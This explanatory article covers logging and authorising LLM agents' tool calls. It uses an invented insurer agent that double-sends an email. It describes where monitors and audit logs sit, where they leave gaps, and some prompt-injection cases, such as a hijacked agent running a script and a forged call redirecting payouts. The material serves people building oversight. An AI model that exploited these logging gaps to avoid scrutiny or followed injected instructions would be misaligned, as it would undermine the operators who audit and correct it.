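# Logging the tool calls of LLM agents: what to record and what to leave out

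## Tool calls and the places where they can be recorded

A large language model (LLM) on its own only produces text. An LLM agent is a program that connects the model to tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a database record, sending an email or running a command, and carries out the model's requests to use them. Each request, known as a tool call, is structured text that names a function and gives its arguments. Since an agent acts on the world through tool calls, anyone who has to answer for its behaviour or check it needs some record of them.

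Deciding what to put in that record is difficult because the raw arguments and results of a call, together called its payload, often contain data that an organisation has a duty to protect, such as medical details, passwords or private letters. Logging every payload creates a second copy of this data, but leaving payloads out may prevent an investigator from working out what happened. Choosing sensibly between these options, or finding a compromise, requires knowing how a tool call travels and where it can be recorded along the way.

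### The agent loop

The model executes nothing. "The model never runs anything on its own", in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for that company's Claude models. Separate code around the model, called the harness, reads the model's output and acts on it. The cycle goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools, with a description of the arguments each one takes.
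2. The model generates either a final answer or one or more tool calls.
3. The harness runs each function and collects the result.
4. The harness adds the calls and their results to the conversation and sends everything to the model again.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model generates an answer with no tool call in it.

One user message can lead to many rounds of tool calls. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin (2026) says the agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

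Here is a call to a tool that looks up insurance claims, in the format that Claude models use:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "c1",
  "name": "read_claim",
  "input": { "claim_id": "4471" }
}
```

The name identifies the function, and the input holds the arguments. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that the id (in practice a longer string than "c1") is used to match the result to its call. The arguments in this call are harmless, but the result is sensitive because it is the text of the claim, including the diagnosis. Once the harness adds the result to the conversation, it becomes part of the model's context, the text from which the model generates every later call.

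The tool boundary is the point where a model's request becomes an action outside the model. It is usually in the harness, but some tools run elsewhere. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the customer's harness typically receives the call and its result together, after the call has run.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A program called an MCP server offers a list of tools, and the harness sends it calls in a fixed JSON format. MCP's maintainers report close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

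### An insurer's support agent

An invented case will serve as the example from here on. An insurer runs a support agent with two tools, one for reading claims and one for sending email. Before the harness runs a call, a policy check tests it against the company's rules and allows it, denies it, or holds it until a person has decided. One afternoon the agent makes four calls:

- **c1:** The agent reads claim 4471, which holds health data.
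- **c2:** The agent tries to email an outside address. The policy check denies the call, because outside mail needs approval.
- **c3:** The agent tries again with changed text. This time the policy check holds the call, an employee approves it, and the harness passes it to the mail service. No answer comes back within the time limit, and the harness reports a timeout to the model.
- **c4:** The agent retries under the same approval, and the mail service confirms.

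The mail arrives twice, and the recipient complains that it contained another person's data.

An ordinary timeout can lead to the double delivery. A timeout means only that no answer arrived in time, and the mail service may well have sent the message before its answer was lost. The current version of MCP leaves the client and server software to resolve this ambiguity. If the connection carrying a response breaks, the client has to reissue the request with a new request ID, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The same version abolished sessions, so nothing in the protocol links one call to the next, as Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) notes for server developers. A mail service behind such a server would receive c3 and c4 as two separate requests unless the harness or the tool's developer had added something to connect them.

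### Four things called logs

People use the word "log" for several kinds of record, which differ in purpose and in who can alter them.

The chat transcript is the saved conversation, including tool calls and their results. It lets a user reread or resume a session, and it is often the fullest copy of the payloads. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves its transcripts as plaintext files on the user's own machine. Anthropic warns that these files include anything that passes through a tool, such as file contents and command output, and says that the program deletes them after 30 days by default, though users can change this. Anyone with write access to the files can alter them, and that may include the agent itself if it has a tool for editing files. A full transcript also does not always match the text the model was working from. When a conversation grows too long, the OpenAI agent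 that Bolin describes replaces the model's input with a shorter version, so the model may generate its two-hundredth call from a condensed version of the first hundred.

Developers use a debugging trace to find out which step of a run was slow or went wrong. It consists of spans, each of which records one timed step, such as a model call or a tool call, and links to the step that started it. A trace can have large gaps even if nobody has done anything improper. Storage costs money, so teams may keep only a percentage of their traces, and OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such data, describes ways to do this. A team that keeps one in twenty will probably have no trace of the insurer's double mail. When several agents work together, the trace may also be split across several logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write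 their own log, and notes that following one request therefore means joining the logs of every agent it reached. The developers who run the tracing system decide what it collects and can generally delete what it has collected.

A security audit log should let people establish who did what, under which permission, and with what outcome, without having to take the developers' word for it. It therefore has to record every action, including refused ones, rather than a sample. Ideally, the agent and the people who run it can add entries but cannot change or remove any. Calling a log an "audit log" does not guarantee this. If it is a database table that the agent's own developers administer, its readers still have to trust those developers.

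The called service also keeps its own log. A mail server records which messages it accepted, when, and how the receiving server responded, mainly so that its operators can trace lost mail. The operators control this log, so if they work for another company, nobody at the insurer can rewrite it, and it is a useful check on the other records. If the insurer hosts its own mail server, the log is only as independent as the two departments involved are from each other.

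### Where to record

**Inside the framework.** Most developers build their harness on a framework, a library that supplies the agent loop, and this is the obvious place to put recording code. A record made there can include the user, the conversation, the arguments, the result, the policy check's decision and the employee's approval, which is more context than any other place offers.

However, it covers only what happens inside the instrumented code. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that has picked up a malicious instruction from a web page. The application's log may show a successful call to "execute script" but not what the script did. This gap is serious for an agent with a tool that runs arbitrary commands, since one log entry can stand for almost any action on the machine. It is much smaller for the insurer's agent, which has two narrow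 tools. Another weakness is that a framework log comes from the same software whose behaviour is in question.

**At a gateway or proxy.** A gateway is a separate server through which tool calls pass on their way out. It can record calls from agents built on quite different frameworks, and a bug in one agent's logging code does not affect it. MCP has recently made this easier. Requests over HTTP now carry the method and the tool's name in headers, outside the message body, so that a gateway can route and authorise calls without parsing the body. For the problem of payloads this is a handy arrangement, because a gateway can log that an agent called the email tool without ever reading the email. (A tool's developer can mark individual arguments for copying into headers as well. The specification advises against doing so with passwords or personal data.)

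The gateway does not have the conversation, so its record shows that a call took place but not what the user had asked for. Now that MCP no longer has sessions, the record also does not show which calls belong to the same task unless the harness attaches a shared trace identifier. The protocol now documents a convention for doing this. Calls that the harness has denied never reach the gateway, nor does anything that leaves the machine by another route, such as a network request from a script.

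A monitor in the operating system's kernel, the core through which programs start other programs, open files and use the network, records actions that no framework has reported. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a monitor with Langfuse, a widely used tracing product that works inside the application. In the test, an agent started a script, the script wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read that file. The Langfuse trace contained the agent's own steps but ended at the file. Each of the kernel monitor's two versions reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 of its runs on each of two processor types, and the monitor slowed the work by 0.2 to 3.5%. The researchers designed the workload to produce this chain, so the result shows that the method works but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed in ordinary use. They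 acknowledge that Langfuse can connect separate programs if those programs pass along a shared trace context.

The kernel record in that test, by contrast, contained no prompts or model calls. A hijacked agent that writes a harmful script leaves much the same trail of file operations as an agent that writes a data analysis script. AgentSight tries to fill this gap by also capturing the agent's traffic with the model, before encryption and after decryption. It then links model output to system events by checking which process started which, whether the same file names or commands appear in both, and whether the event followed within 100 to 500 milliseconds. Zheng and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.9% over three programming tasks.

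These clues fail when the effect comes late. If an agent sets up a scheduled job, the system's scheduler runs it perhaps an hour later, in a process that the agent did not start. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore attach a label to every file the agent writes, and the label passes to any process that later opens or runs the file. They used these labels to trace a delayed job back to the exchange with the model that had led to it. The method added up to 8% to running time. They tested only two such cases and acknowledge that they have not measured how often the labels produce false links or miss real ones.

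The called service's own record is the closest to the call's actual effect. For an email tool, it shows whether the email was sent, which someone reading the agent's logs can only infer from the service's response. It contains nothing about calls that never arrived and very little about why a call was made, because the service usually receives a request from an account without information about the user or conversation behind it.

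Applied to the insurer, and assuming that its policy check and its approvals run in the harness, the four places would yield these records:

| Place | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Call and result | Call and denial | Call, approval, timeout | Call and confirmation |
| Gateway | Call and result | Nothing | Call, no answer | Call and confirmation |
| Operating system | Connection to the claims system | Nothing | Connection to the mail service | Connection to the mail service |
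| Called service | Access to claim 4471 | Nothing | Mail sent | Mail sent |

Only the framework's record contains the denied attempt, and only the mail service's record shows that c3 succeeded. An investigator needs both records and a way to match their entries. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* that few existing systems combine rich context from inside the agent with observation from outside it.

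### What an investigator would ask

Some of the questions that the recipient's complaint raises are about how the system handled the calls:

- For whom was the agent working, and did that person ask for the mail?
- Which rule led to the denial of c2, and why did the policy check hold c3 instead of denying it as well?
- Who approved c3, and did the approval cover one mail or any number of attempts?
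- Did c3 fail, or did it succeed without an answer?
- Did the agent make other calls that no record contains, and has anyone altered the entries that exist?

Others are about what the calls contained:

- Whose data was in the mail?
- What changed in the text between c2 and c3, and did c4 carry the same text as c3?
- What did the employee have on the screen when approving, the full message or only the address?
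- Did the other person's data come from claim 4471 or from somewhere else?

The last of these is the hardest to answer from separate log entries, even complete ones, because it requires tracing data from one call's result into another call's arguments. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents' actions, recommends recording that path explicitly, as a chain from the source of each argument through the call's output to whatever later used that output.

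## The stages between the model's request and its effect

Most of these questions have a definite answer at some moment while the agent is working, often at only one moment. For example, it is easy to record what was on the employee's screen during the approval, but nearly impossible to establish this a month later.

A harness that checks its calls thoroughly takes each one through six stages, though many agents merge or skip some. A call that fails early skips to the last stage, because the model normally gets a response even when the call has had no effect.

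| Stage | What goes in | How it can end | What to record here or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing and validation | The model's output and the tool's schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts | Valid call, or error | Why a call got no further |
| Policy check | The valid call, the rules, and the principal (the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts) | Allow, deny, or hold | Which version of which rule decided |
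| Human approval | The held call, as the reviewer sees it | Approval, rejection, or no answer in time | What the reviewer saw |
| Execution | The call as the harness finally sends it | Result, error, or timeout | How each attempt ended |
| Output sanitisation (filtering the result) | The raw result | Unchanged, partly removed, or withheld | What the filter removed |
| Return to the model | The filtered result, a refusal, or an error message | Full text, shortened text, or nothing | The text the model received |

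### Who has to do what under MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides these duties between the server and the client, the part of the harness that calls the server. Under the July 2026 version of its specification, servers must validate all inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Clients should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user the arguments before sending them, validate results before the model receives them, set timeouts, and log tool use for auditing.

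Because the list says "should" rather than "must", a client that keeps no log still conforms to the standard. The list doesn't require servers to log anything, and it leaves open whether "tool usage" includes calls that the client refused to send. The previous version of the Model Context Protocol had nearly the same list, so the large changes of July left this part almost unchanged. However, the July release deprecated Logging, a feature through which servers send log messages to clients, with a promise that it will keep working for at least twelve months.

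### Parsing and validation

Parsing turns the model's text into a function name and a set of arguments. Validation then compares the arguments with the schema. The insurer's email tool might have this one:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "to": { "type": "string" },
    "body": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["to", "body"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A call without a recipient fails validation, and so does a call with a number in place of the body. The last line rejects any argument that the schema does not list. Without it, the model could add a "bcc" argument and the call would still be valid, which is harmless only if the tool ignores the argument.

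*Governed MCP* (2026) is a design that moves the checks on tool calls into the operating system's kernel. At this stage, it rejects a call that names an unknown tool, lacks a required field or contains a value of the wrong type, and it writes an audit record for each rejection. Many logs would omit these attempts, because the harness may not treat a malformed request as a tool call. MCP reports errors in two ways. An unknown tool or a malformed request produces a protocol error, which the client may or may not pass on to the model. A date in the wrong format produces an ordinary result with an error flag, so that the model can correct the date and try again. In a log that records only "result received", the second case would look like a success.

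If the insurer's agent asked for a tool called "delete_claim", which does not exist, no gateway or called service would have any trace of the request. One such request is harmless, but ten in an afternoon would suggest that something in the agent's context was steering it towards deleting claims. If the harness repairs malformed calls instead of rejecting them, the log should also record the repairs, because the call that runs differs from the one the model generated.

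### A valid call can still be forbidden

The call c2 passes validation. Its recipient is a string, as the schema requires, and this kind of schema can't express that mail to this address needs approval. Whether a call needs approval is a matter of authorisation, which depends on who the agent is working for and what the rules permit that person to do.

Popular software often leaves this step out. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes capability gating, which determines which tools an agent has, from per-call authorisation, which determines whether a call with particular argument values may go ahead. He read the public source code of specific versions of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. In each, he followed the path from the model's call to the tool's execution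 and looked for a check of the argument values that would block the call if the check itself failed. All three restrict which tools an agent can use, but none checks argument values against a policy by default.

LangChain, for instance, looks up the tool by name, usually validates the form of the arguments, and runs the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but they can't rely on these functions to block it, and an approval step exists only if the developer adds one. When the model calls a missing tool, LlamaIndex sends it a "not found" message and raises no security event. The Stripe toolkit restricts actions through a fixed list and the permissions of the access key, but within those bounds it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

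Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and the framework ran it against a mock payment system. When he put his own gate, ScopeGate, in front of the tool, it denied the same call because the account was not on the operator's list. That list has to come from outside the model, because if the model can add to it, an instruction that corrupts the call can also add the attacker's account.

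Mellafe Zuvic, who also proposes a remedy, audited the defaults and did not survey running systems or examine what Stripe's remote servers may add. A careful developer can add the missing check to any of the three, but a deployment that relies on the defaults has no authorisation decision to log. Its records can show that a call was well formed and that it ran, and readers may easily mistake this for evidence that the call was permitted.

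### Two designs for the policy check

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a check that developers can add to 14 existing frameworks. Code inside the application intercepts each call, sends the name and arguments to a separate gateway, and waits. The gateway then works in three steps:

1. It extracts every piece of text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns for known dangers, such as database commands hidden in ordinary input.
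3. It applies the operator's policies and answers with allow, block or pending.

High-risk calls stay pending until a person reviews them. In tests on a local installation, passing through the gateway took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, against a second or more for a typical model response. The gateway blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' collection and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries containing the word OR, which also appears in a common attack. The attacks came from documented techniques, which the gateway's patterns cover, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. None of the patterns named in the paper would recognise a diagnosis in ordinary prose.

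*Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that AEGIS stores allow, block, pending and approval as separate states. This is useful for logging, because a log that kept only the final state of c3 would not show that the call had waited for a person.

Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, takes a different approach. His Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) is a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, and it puts every call through four layers of checks:

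1. Fixed limits apply to every session. No text argument may exceed 10,000 characters, for example, and a tool's schema must not have changed since the agent first used it.
2. A provenance check traces where the call's inputs came from.
3. Automatic limits follow from the schema, such as a maximum of 50 characters for optional text.
4. The operator's own rules come last.

ARM stops checking a call at the first layer that denies it. It can only allow or deny a call, so it has no equivalent of the insurer's hold. Its audit log records each layer's result, so a reader can see how far a denied call got.

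The provenance check uses a graph whose nodes are the calls, the data they returned, and the calls that ARM denied. Links show which result went into which later call. The graph includes denied calls because a denial gives the agent information that can influence what it does next. ARM therefore links each denied call to the next call and denies that one too.

Taken literally, this rule would stop c3 merely because it comes straight after the denial of c2. Chinaei acknowledges that the rule can flag harmless calls and miss influence that appears later. He tested ARM on three attacks he had constructed himself. It stopped all three, and each check took less than a millisecond, but three attacks are too little evidence to estimate how often ARM would obstruct ordinary work. Keeping denials as connected events looks worthwhile even without the blocking rule, because an investigator could see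 at once that c3 followed a refusal.

A more basic difficulty is linking each call to the data behind it. ARM's published algorithm takes the list of earlier results behind a call as an input, so something else has to supply that list. When a model has rewritten several documents into one email, it may be unclear which results belong on the list.

Neither design solves the problem of sensitive payloads. AEGIS stores full arguments and outputs. ARM's audit log contains the arguments of every call, including denied ones, so if a policy check blocked an email, the log would still hold its full text.

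### Checks that did not run

The time spent on each check adds up over hundreds of calls. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), looking up a fixed rule takes microseconds, while reasoning about the task and the origin of the arguments can take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The rule-based checks in *AgentWall* (2026) averaged 0.198 milliseconds. Checks that use a language model can take much longer. The one in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which decides whether to execute, ask or refuse and gives a reason, took 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent's own model.

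Developers therefore have good reason to exempt calls that look safe. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), the researchers sorted 69 tools by hand and let the 44 that only read the user's own data bypass the main checks. They argue that a manipulated read does no harm until the agent writes or sends something, and those calls are still checked. Under such a policy, c1 would skip these checks even though it brought health data into the agent's context. This may be a reasonable trade, but the accurate record for c1 would then be "exempt", since "allowed" would misleadingly suggest that it had passed the checks.

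A system's design can also unintentionally let tool calls bypass a check. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports timings for the stages of a real product, but the access check produced no measurements during ordinary runs because tool calls in that mode did not pass through it. The researchers had to run a separate test to time it. A list of denials would not have exposed the gap, because it would be empty whether the check was skipped or ran every time and found nothing wrong.

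Policy checks also go wrong in more ordinary ways. An early version of ScopeGate checked payments by testing whether the amount was greater than the ceiling. That test is always false for the special numeric value NaN ("not a number"), so a payment with that amount passed. The log would have shown, accurately, that the payment had passed the ceiling check. In one of AgentWall's tests, the policy denied a command to delete a temporary directory instead of prompting the user.

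That mix-up between denying and asking resembles what happened at the insurer, where the policy check denied c2 and held c3. Perhaps the changed text put c3 into another category, someone had edited the rule in between, or the rules contradicted each other. Neither email would show which of these happened, but the identifier and version of the rule that decided each call probably would, if the insurer keeps its old rules.

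### Waiting for a person

When AEGIS holds a call, it suspends the agent entirely. The intercepting code checks for a decision every two seconds and gives up after five minutes, while a reviewer looks at the tool's name, the full arguments and the warning signs that the scan found. The system's builder has to decide whether a timeout counts as a refusal. Either way, the log needs to record timeouts separately from rejections by a reviewer, because a timeout may mean that no one looked at the call.

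An MCP server can now request confirmation in the middle of a call. The server responds that it needs more input, and the client resends the original call with the user's answer attached. The resent call has a new ID, as does a request reissued after a broken connection, so one approved action can appear in a log as two requests. These look much like c3 and c4, which were two separate attempts. The server may include state for the client to send back, which would help connect the two requests, but it does not have to.

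An approval covers only what the reviewer saw. If the insurer's screen showed only the address and the subject line, the employee approved mail to that address without considering the health data in it. No later stage can record what the screen showed, because the mail service receives the same message regardless of how much of it the employee saw.

### When the decision and the effect differ

An approval or rejection in the log shows that a person answered the request. It does not show that an approved action happened, or that nothing happened after a rejection. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested both by checking the state of the business data after each run, such as the status of an order. They ignored the agent's account of what it had done.

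They first tested the models in a simulated online shop, using 100 situations in which an agent had proposed an action. Each of three models went through every situation twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. None of the 300 rejected actions took place, but seven of the 300 approved ones remained unfinished. In one case, the model made one of two approved cancellations and then asked for permission to make the other, although it already had that permission. Not all seven are clear errors. In another case, the model reported a price difference and asked the customer to confirm it, which most customers would probably want.

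The harness caused much larger losses. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, can pause a run for approval and resume it later. Deng and colleagues held the proposed calls fixed, so that the model could not be at fault, and found that CrewAI failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions. It carried out none of the 672 rejected ones. CrewAI had stored the approval and the business data correctly, but when a run paused where parallel branches join or where it chooses between branches, it never returned to the approved step after resuming. After the researchers repaired the scheduling code, CrewAI carried out all 672 approved actions.

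Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one of two parallel cancellations when the approvals for both arrived in the same reply. This happened in all three tasks and with all three models. When the approvals arrived separately, the kit carried out both cancellations.

An approval can also remain in effect after the conditions that justified it have changed. In a simulated bank running on the Agno framework, a person approved a transfer on the condition that a certain reserve remained in the account. Another payment then settled and used up the reserve. The agent still made the transfer in all four such runs with each model.

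Deng and colleagues examined public workflows for n8n, a program for automating business tasks. They could compare 59 workflows under both of the reviewer's possible answers. Four of these carried out the protected action after the reviewer had chosen "Reject". Three of the four never checked the answer. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but a step in that branch set the status to "Approved".

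These figures do not show how often approvals fail in deployed systems, because the researchers looked for situations likely to cause trouble, and the 672 approvals in the CrewAI test come from 42 proposals run under many variations. The experiments do show that software can store a decision correctly and still fail to act on it, and that no one could detect this failure from the approval log. At the insurer, the log could contain an employee's approval of c3 whether the software sent no mail, one mail or two.

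### Execution

Execution begins when the harness sends the call and ends when it has a result, an error or a timeout. Of these, the timeout is the most awkward to record. Since it leaves open whether the mail went out, the accurate entry for c3 is that the harness sent the request and does not know the outcome. If the log has no such value, somebody's code will choose "failed" or "succeeded", and a reader will take it for an observation. (Whether the harness should write an entry before it sends the call is a question about keeping the record complete.)

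Even a result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a tool can return wrong data in the right format. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark called ToolMaze, in which agents had the most trouble recovering when a tool returned plausible but corrupted data with no error code, which they trusted. If the claims system had answered c1 with another customer's file, the log would show a successful read of claim 4471. MCP also lets a tool's developer publish a schema for results, and clients should validate results against it, but the other customer's claim would pass that check.

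Execution may also succeed only in part. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that monitors a program during a tool call and can block individual file accesses or network requests, returning a permission error to the program. A call that passed the policy check may therefore include several blocked operations, and recording only one outcome for the whole call would hide them.

The log needs to record the outcome of each attempt separately. If the harness retries automatically after a timeout, a mail service may receive three requests for one call by the model. On the agent's side, only the code that sends the requests can count them.

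### Filtering the result

Sanitisation can protect data by removing details the agent does not need, such as bank details, or protect the agent by removing text that looks like an instruction to the model, which someone could have planted in a document. A filter can miss such material, or remove too much and leave the agent working from an incomplete claim.

MCP requires servers to sanitise tool outputs but does not specify how, or whether a log should record the output before or after it is sanitised.

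Logging the result before filtering gives an investigator the most information. It shows what the claims system returned, and comparing that with what the model received shows whether the filter worked. But it also means that anyone who can read the log can read all the material that someone decided was too sensitive or too dangerous to pass on.

Logging after filtering avoids that. The log then contains what the model received, which is usually the more relevant text for explaining why the agent did something. It still contains sensitive data, because the insurer's agent needs some health data to do its job and anything the filter missed is logged too. The log also doesn't show what the filter removed. If an agent misreads a claim because the filter deleted the decisive paragraph, the error will look like the model's mistake.

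A third option is to store neither version and to record only what kind of material the filter removed, and how much. For c1 such a sanitisation report might look like this:

```json
{
  "call": "c1",
  "filter_version": "12",
  "removed": [
    { "kind": "bank details", "items": 1, "characters": 22 },
    { "kind": "third-party name", "items": 2, "characters": 27 }
  ]
}
```

This entry contains no name or account number, yet it helps answer the hardest question about the complaint, which is where the data in the mail came from. It shows that claim 4471 contained other people's names, so the claim is a plausible source. An entry recording that the filter removed 300 characters of instruction-like text from a claim would be equally useful, because it would warn that somebody may have tried to hijack the agent without storing the instruction itself.

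The report lists only what the filter recognised. If claim 4471 mentioned three other people and the filter found two, the report lists two, and the third name is still in the model's context. An empty list may mean that there was nothing to remove or that the filter missed something. A missing report may mean that the filter never ran. If the insurer knows the filter's version, it can run that version on test documents to find out what it tends to miss.

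Some reports would also reveal too much. "HIV test result, 1 item" discloses nearly everything the filter was supposed to conceal, so the categories have to be broad. An exact character count can help someone guess a name from a short list, so a range is safer.

Reporting what was removed is also difficult in practice. Under MCP, the server must sanitise tool output, and the harness cannot report material it never received. The specification defines no format for such a report, so the developers of the server and the harness would have to agree on one.

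### Return to the model

In the last stage, the harness adds a result to the model's context, which may differ from what the tool returned. The harness may shorten a long result or translate an error code into a sentence. AgentBouncer is designed to append a note about any actions it refused, so that the model can understand the permission errors. Any of these changes can go wrong without affecting earlier records. For example, the log may hold the complete text of a claim when the model received only the first page.

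In the insurer's case, this stage may explain the second mail. The harness reported a timeout to the model after c3. If the message read "sending failed", it was reasonable for the model to retry, and whoever wrote the message is at fault. If it read "no answer received, the mail may already have gone out", the retry is harder to excuse. The gateway entry and the two mails in the mail service's log would be the same in either case.

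## The decision record, field by field

A harness can record how it handled c3 without keeping the mail itself. It needs only the call's decision metadata: the requester, the rule applied, the policy check's result, the approver, and the call's outcome. The log entry that holds this metadata is a decision record. Keeping decision records but no payload is called metadata-only logging.

Here is a decision record for c3 as it might look after the timeout. The field names follow no standard.

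```json
{
  "identity": {
    "principal": "user-208",
    "agent": "claims-support",
    "agent_version": "3.2",
    "model": "model-a-2026-08",
    "harness_version": "5.14"
  },
  "linkage": {
    "session": "s-7710",
    "call": "c3",
    "parent_call": null,
    "user_message": "m-2",
    "lineage": { "basis": "in context", "calls": ["c1", "c2"] }
  },
  "tool": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "version": "2.3",
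    "schema_fingerprint": "9f2c61d0"
  },
  "decision": {
    "verdict": "hold",
    "rule": "mail-07",
    "policy_version": "41",
    "reason_code": "OUTSIDE_RECIPIENT"
  },
  "approval": {
    "id": "a-55",
    "answer": "approved",
    "approver": "employee-17",
    "scope": "call",
    "given_for": "c3",
    "arguments_shown": ["to"],
    "uses_allowed": 1,
    "use": 1
  },
  "outcome": {
    "status": "unknown",
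    "cause": "timeout",
    "attempts": 1,
    "duration_ms": 30000,
    "result_bytes": null,
    "sanitisation": null,
    "message_to_model": "timeout-1"
  },
  "time": {
    "requested": "2026-09-14T14:07:31.204Z",
    "decided": "2026-09-14T14:07:31.213Z",
    "answered": "2026-09-14T14:11:52.640Z",
    "sent": "2026-09-14T14:11:52.655Z",
    "ended": "2026-09-14T14:12:22.655Z"
  }
}
```

A null means there was nothing to record. For example, the sanitisation report is null because no result came back for the filter to process.

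### Identity and linkage

The principal field records who the agent was working for. One name is enough for the insurer's agent, but not for a system where a main agent hands work to sub-agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes five layers of principals: the human user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the endpoint that carries out the call. It treats each call as having an ordered chain of principals. If the record kept only the end of that chain, an investigator might find a sub-agent's service account but not the customer it was working for.

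An investigator will find it harder to establish whether the customer asked for the mail. The "user_message" field identifies the user's last message before the call, which an investigator with access to the transcript can look up. Without the transcript, the field shows only that there was a message.

The version fields help establish whether an update caused a fault. After Deng and colleagues repaired CrewAI's scheduling code, approved actions that had previously vanished went through. A log that spanned the repair but didn't record the harness version would make the software look unreliable for no visible reason.

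The session identifier groups the insurer's four calls. The harness has to generate it, since MCP no longer has sessions. The parent call is the call during which this one was made. For example, if a main agent calls a sub-agent and the sub-agent sends an email, the call to the sub-agent is the parent of the email call. The field is null for c3 because the insurer has only one agent.

Lineage records which earlier results a call's inputs came from. It is easy to confuse with the parent call, and *Authorization Architectures* recommends keeping two graphs, one for who delegated authority to whom and one for where information came from. A sub-agent's call to send an email may have the main agent's call as its parent, while the email's text comes from a document that neither agent's principal wrote.

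The record for c3 lists the results that were in the context when the model wrote the email, and it includes a note that this is the basis of the list. The harness has that information because it assembled the context, but it can't detect which of those results the model used. Only c1 returned customer data, so if the other person's details came from a tool result, they came from c1. They could also have come from something the user typed. This kind of list works for a session of four calls, but after two hundred it would include nearly every earlier result and be of little use to an investigator.

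### Tool and decision

A tool's name is not enough to identify what ran, because its developer can change the tool without renaming it. The record therefore includes a schema fingerprint, a short value computed from the tool's schema that changes with practically any edit to the schema. If the email tool had gained a "bcc" argument since the last review, its fingerprint would differ from the reviewed one. The fingerprint does not detect code changes that leave the schema the same, so the record also has a version field, which detects them only if the developer updates the version number.

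An investigator can use the decision fields to find out why the policy check denied c2 and then held c3. Suppose both records list policy version 41, but the record for c2 lists rule mail-04 and the record for c3 lists mail-07. Then nobody edited the policy between the two calls, and the changed text must have brought the call under a different rule. The investigator can read both rules in the archived policy to see how they differ. If the rule had been the same and the version different, the investigator would need to ask whoever edited the policy.

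The verdict stays at "hold" after a person approves the call, so that the record still shows that the call had to wait. Some systems need more values than allow, deny and hold. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that the administrator settings of Cursor, a coding tool, have four: allow, warn, require step-up (an extra confirmation) and deny.

The reason code comes from a fixed list that belongs to the policy. A fixed list lets the insurer count how many calls it held for each reason, and it prevents a talkative policy check from copying part of the email into the log. (A record that lacks one of these fields can leave a rule undecidable, meaning that the record alone does not show whether anyone broke it.)

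### Approval and the number of uses

"Approved by employee-17" would be a poor record. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for approvals in automated workflows, points out that a log entry saying "Alice approved" does not identify what she approved, the route by which it would run, or the policy version her approval covered. The record for c3 therefore identifies the call the employee approved and lists the names of the arguments shown on the screen. The list contains only "to", so the employee saw the address but not the body. The record shows this without storing the address or the body.

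The record has a scope field because one approval covers more in some systems than in others. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* reports that LangChain's interrupt function and ChatGPT Actions tie an approval to the tool rather than to the exact command. In such a system, employee-17 would have approved the use of the email tool, whatever the email's text.

The last two approval fields hold the number of uses allowed and the number of this use. They matter because agents often repeat a call after an unclear result. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, ran models from three families through 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and messages. Each action had four versions with different unclear endings, and the researchers ran each version three times per family, which gave 10,152 runs. In 39.8% of them, the model proposed an equivalent call again. The rate depended on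 the ending:

| Ending | Runs with an equivalent second call |
|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Handover to another agent, or restart | 24% |

These figures suggest that c4 was unremarkable for an agent that had just seen a timeout. They do not show how often agents repeat calls in ordinary work, because every run was designed to have an unclear ending.

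A common safeguard is to turn each approval into a single-use token that the executing program must present. Xu and colleagues show that this doesn't always prevent an action from running twice. Suppose a user approves a transfer of $500, the system issues a token, and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent asks again. A system that tracks only tokens will refuse the old one but issue a new one, and the money goes out twice even though no token was reused. In the experiment, such a system issued a new token for every one of the 4,036 repeated proposals.

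Their remedy attaches the count to the approval. Its durable record has three main parts: the action (the user, the operation, the complete arguments and the target), the event in which the user confirmed it, and a budget *b*, the number of times the action may happen. Three counts must then stay within the budget:

N(effect) ≤ N(admitted) ≤ N(issued) ≤ *b*

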